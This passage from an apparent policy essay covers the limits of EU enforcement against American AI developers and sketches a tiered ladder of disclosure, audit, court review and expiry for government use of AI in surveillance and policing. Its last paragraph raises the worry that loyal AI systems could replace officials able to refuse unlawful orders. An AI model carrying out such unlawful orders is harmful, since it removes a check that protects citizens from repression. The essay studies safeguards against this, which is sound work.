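This pressure has not stopped enforcement. In 2026 the Commission also ordered Google to open Android, designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and moved towards designating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Nobody can tell how much more the Commission would have done without the threats. Its fines under the Digital Markets Act have been far below the maximum, which could reflect caution about trade, but authorities often start with low fines under a new law.

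A more basic weakness, revealed by the June export controls, is that the American government can forbid an American developer to serve European customers even if the EU orders it to. For almost three weeks, Europeans could not use Fable 5, regardless of European law. The EU could therefore plausibly enforce disclosure, audits and many access duties, but European access to a frontier model depends on American consent.

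Moving enforcement to an agency outside the trade talks would help, although EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can give it. Duties that start on a fixed date would help more quickly, because a commissioner under pressure would find it harder to bargain them away.

### A ladder for governments

All of these executors would judge companies. Stead and Hobbs, who call the Anthropic dispute a "warning shot", also worry about governments that use AI for mass surveillance, automated law enforcement and political repression. A ladder for governments would need indicators of how officials use AI and triggers that the government being measured does not control. The numbers in this sketch are illustrative.

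| Tier | Trigger | Response | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any use of AI in policing, surveillance, public benefits or weapons | Yearly inventory, with a secret part for legislators | Automatic |
| Audit | An agency makes over 10% of its enforcement decisions without an official deciding each one, or has exclusive access to a frontier model for over 30 days | Audit of errors, targets and contracts | The legislature's auditor |
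| Review | AI would analyse the messages or movements of over 1% of the population | Approval for six months at a time, after a lawyer has argued against it | Court |
| Expiry | One year since the court first approved the use | The power and its funding end | Automatic, unless the legislature votes to renew |

US federal agencies already publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but the rules exempt intelligence agencies and most military uses, which matter most for power concentration. Auditors inside the executive branch are also a weak safeguard, because the president can fire them. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal departments, in one night.

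Expiry dates work better than a power to cancel. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. With an expiry date, the emergency would have ended unless Congress voted to extend it. Legislatures tend to renew such powers, but they can add limits when they do. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, and its 2024 renewal tightened the rules on FBI searches of the data.

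The ladder assumes that officials obey the courts and the legislature. A court ruling would have little effect if, as Stead and Hobbs fear, loyal AI systems had replaced the people who could refuse an order. The ladder would therefore also have to track how many people it would still take to carry out an unlawful order. Before each major surveillance or weapons system goes into use, an auditor could count the officials able to stop it and report any fall in that number to the legislature.
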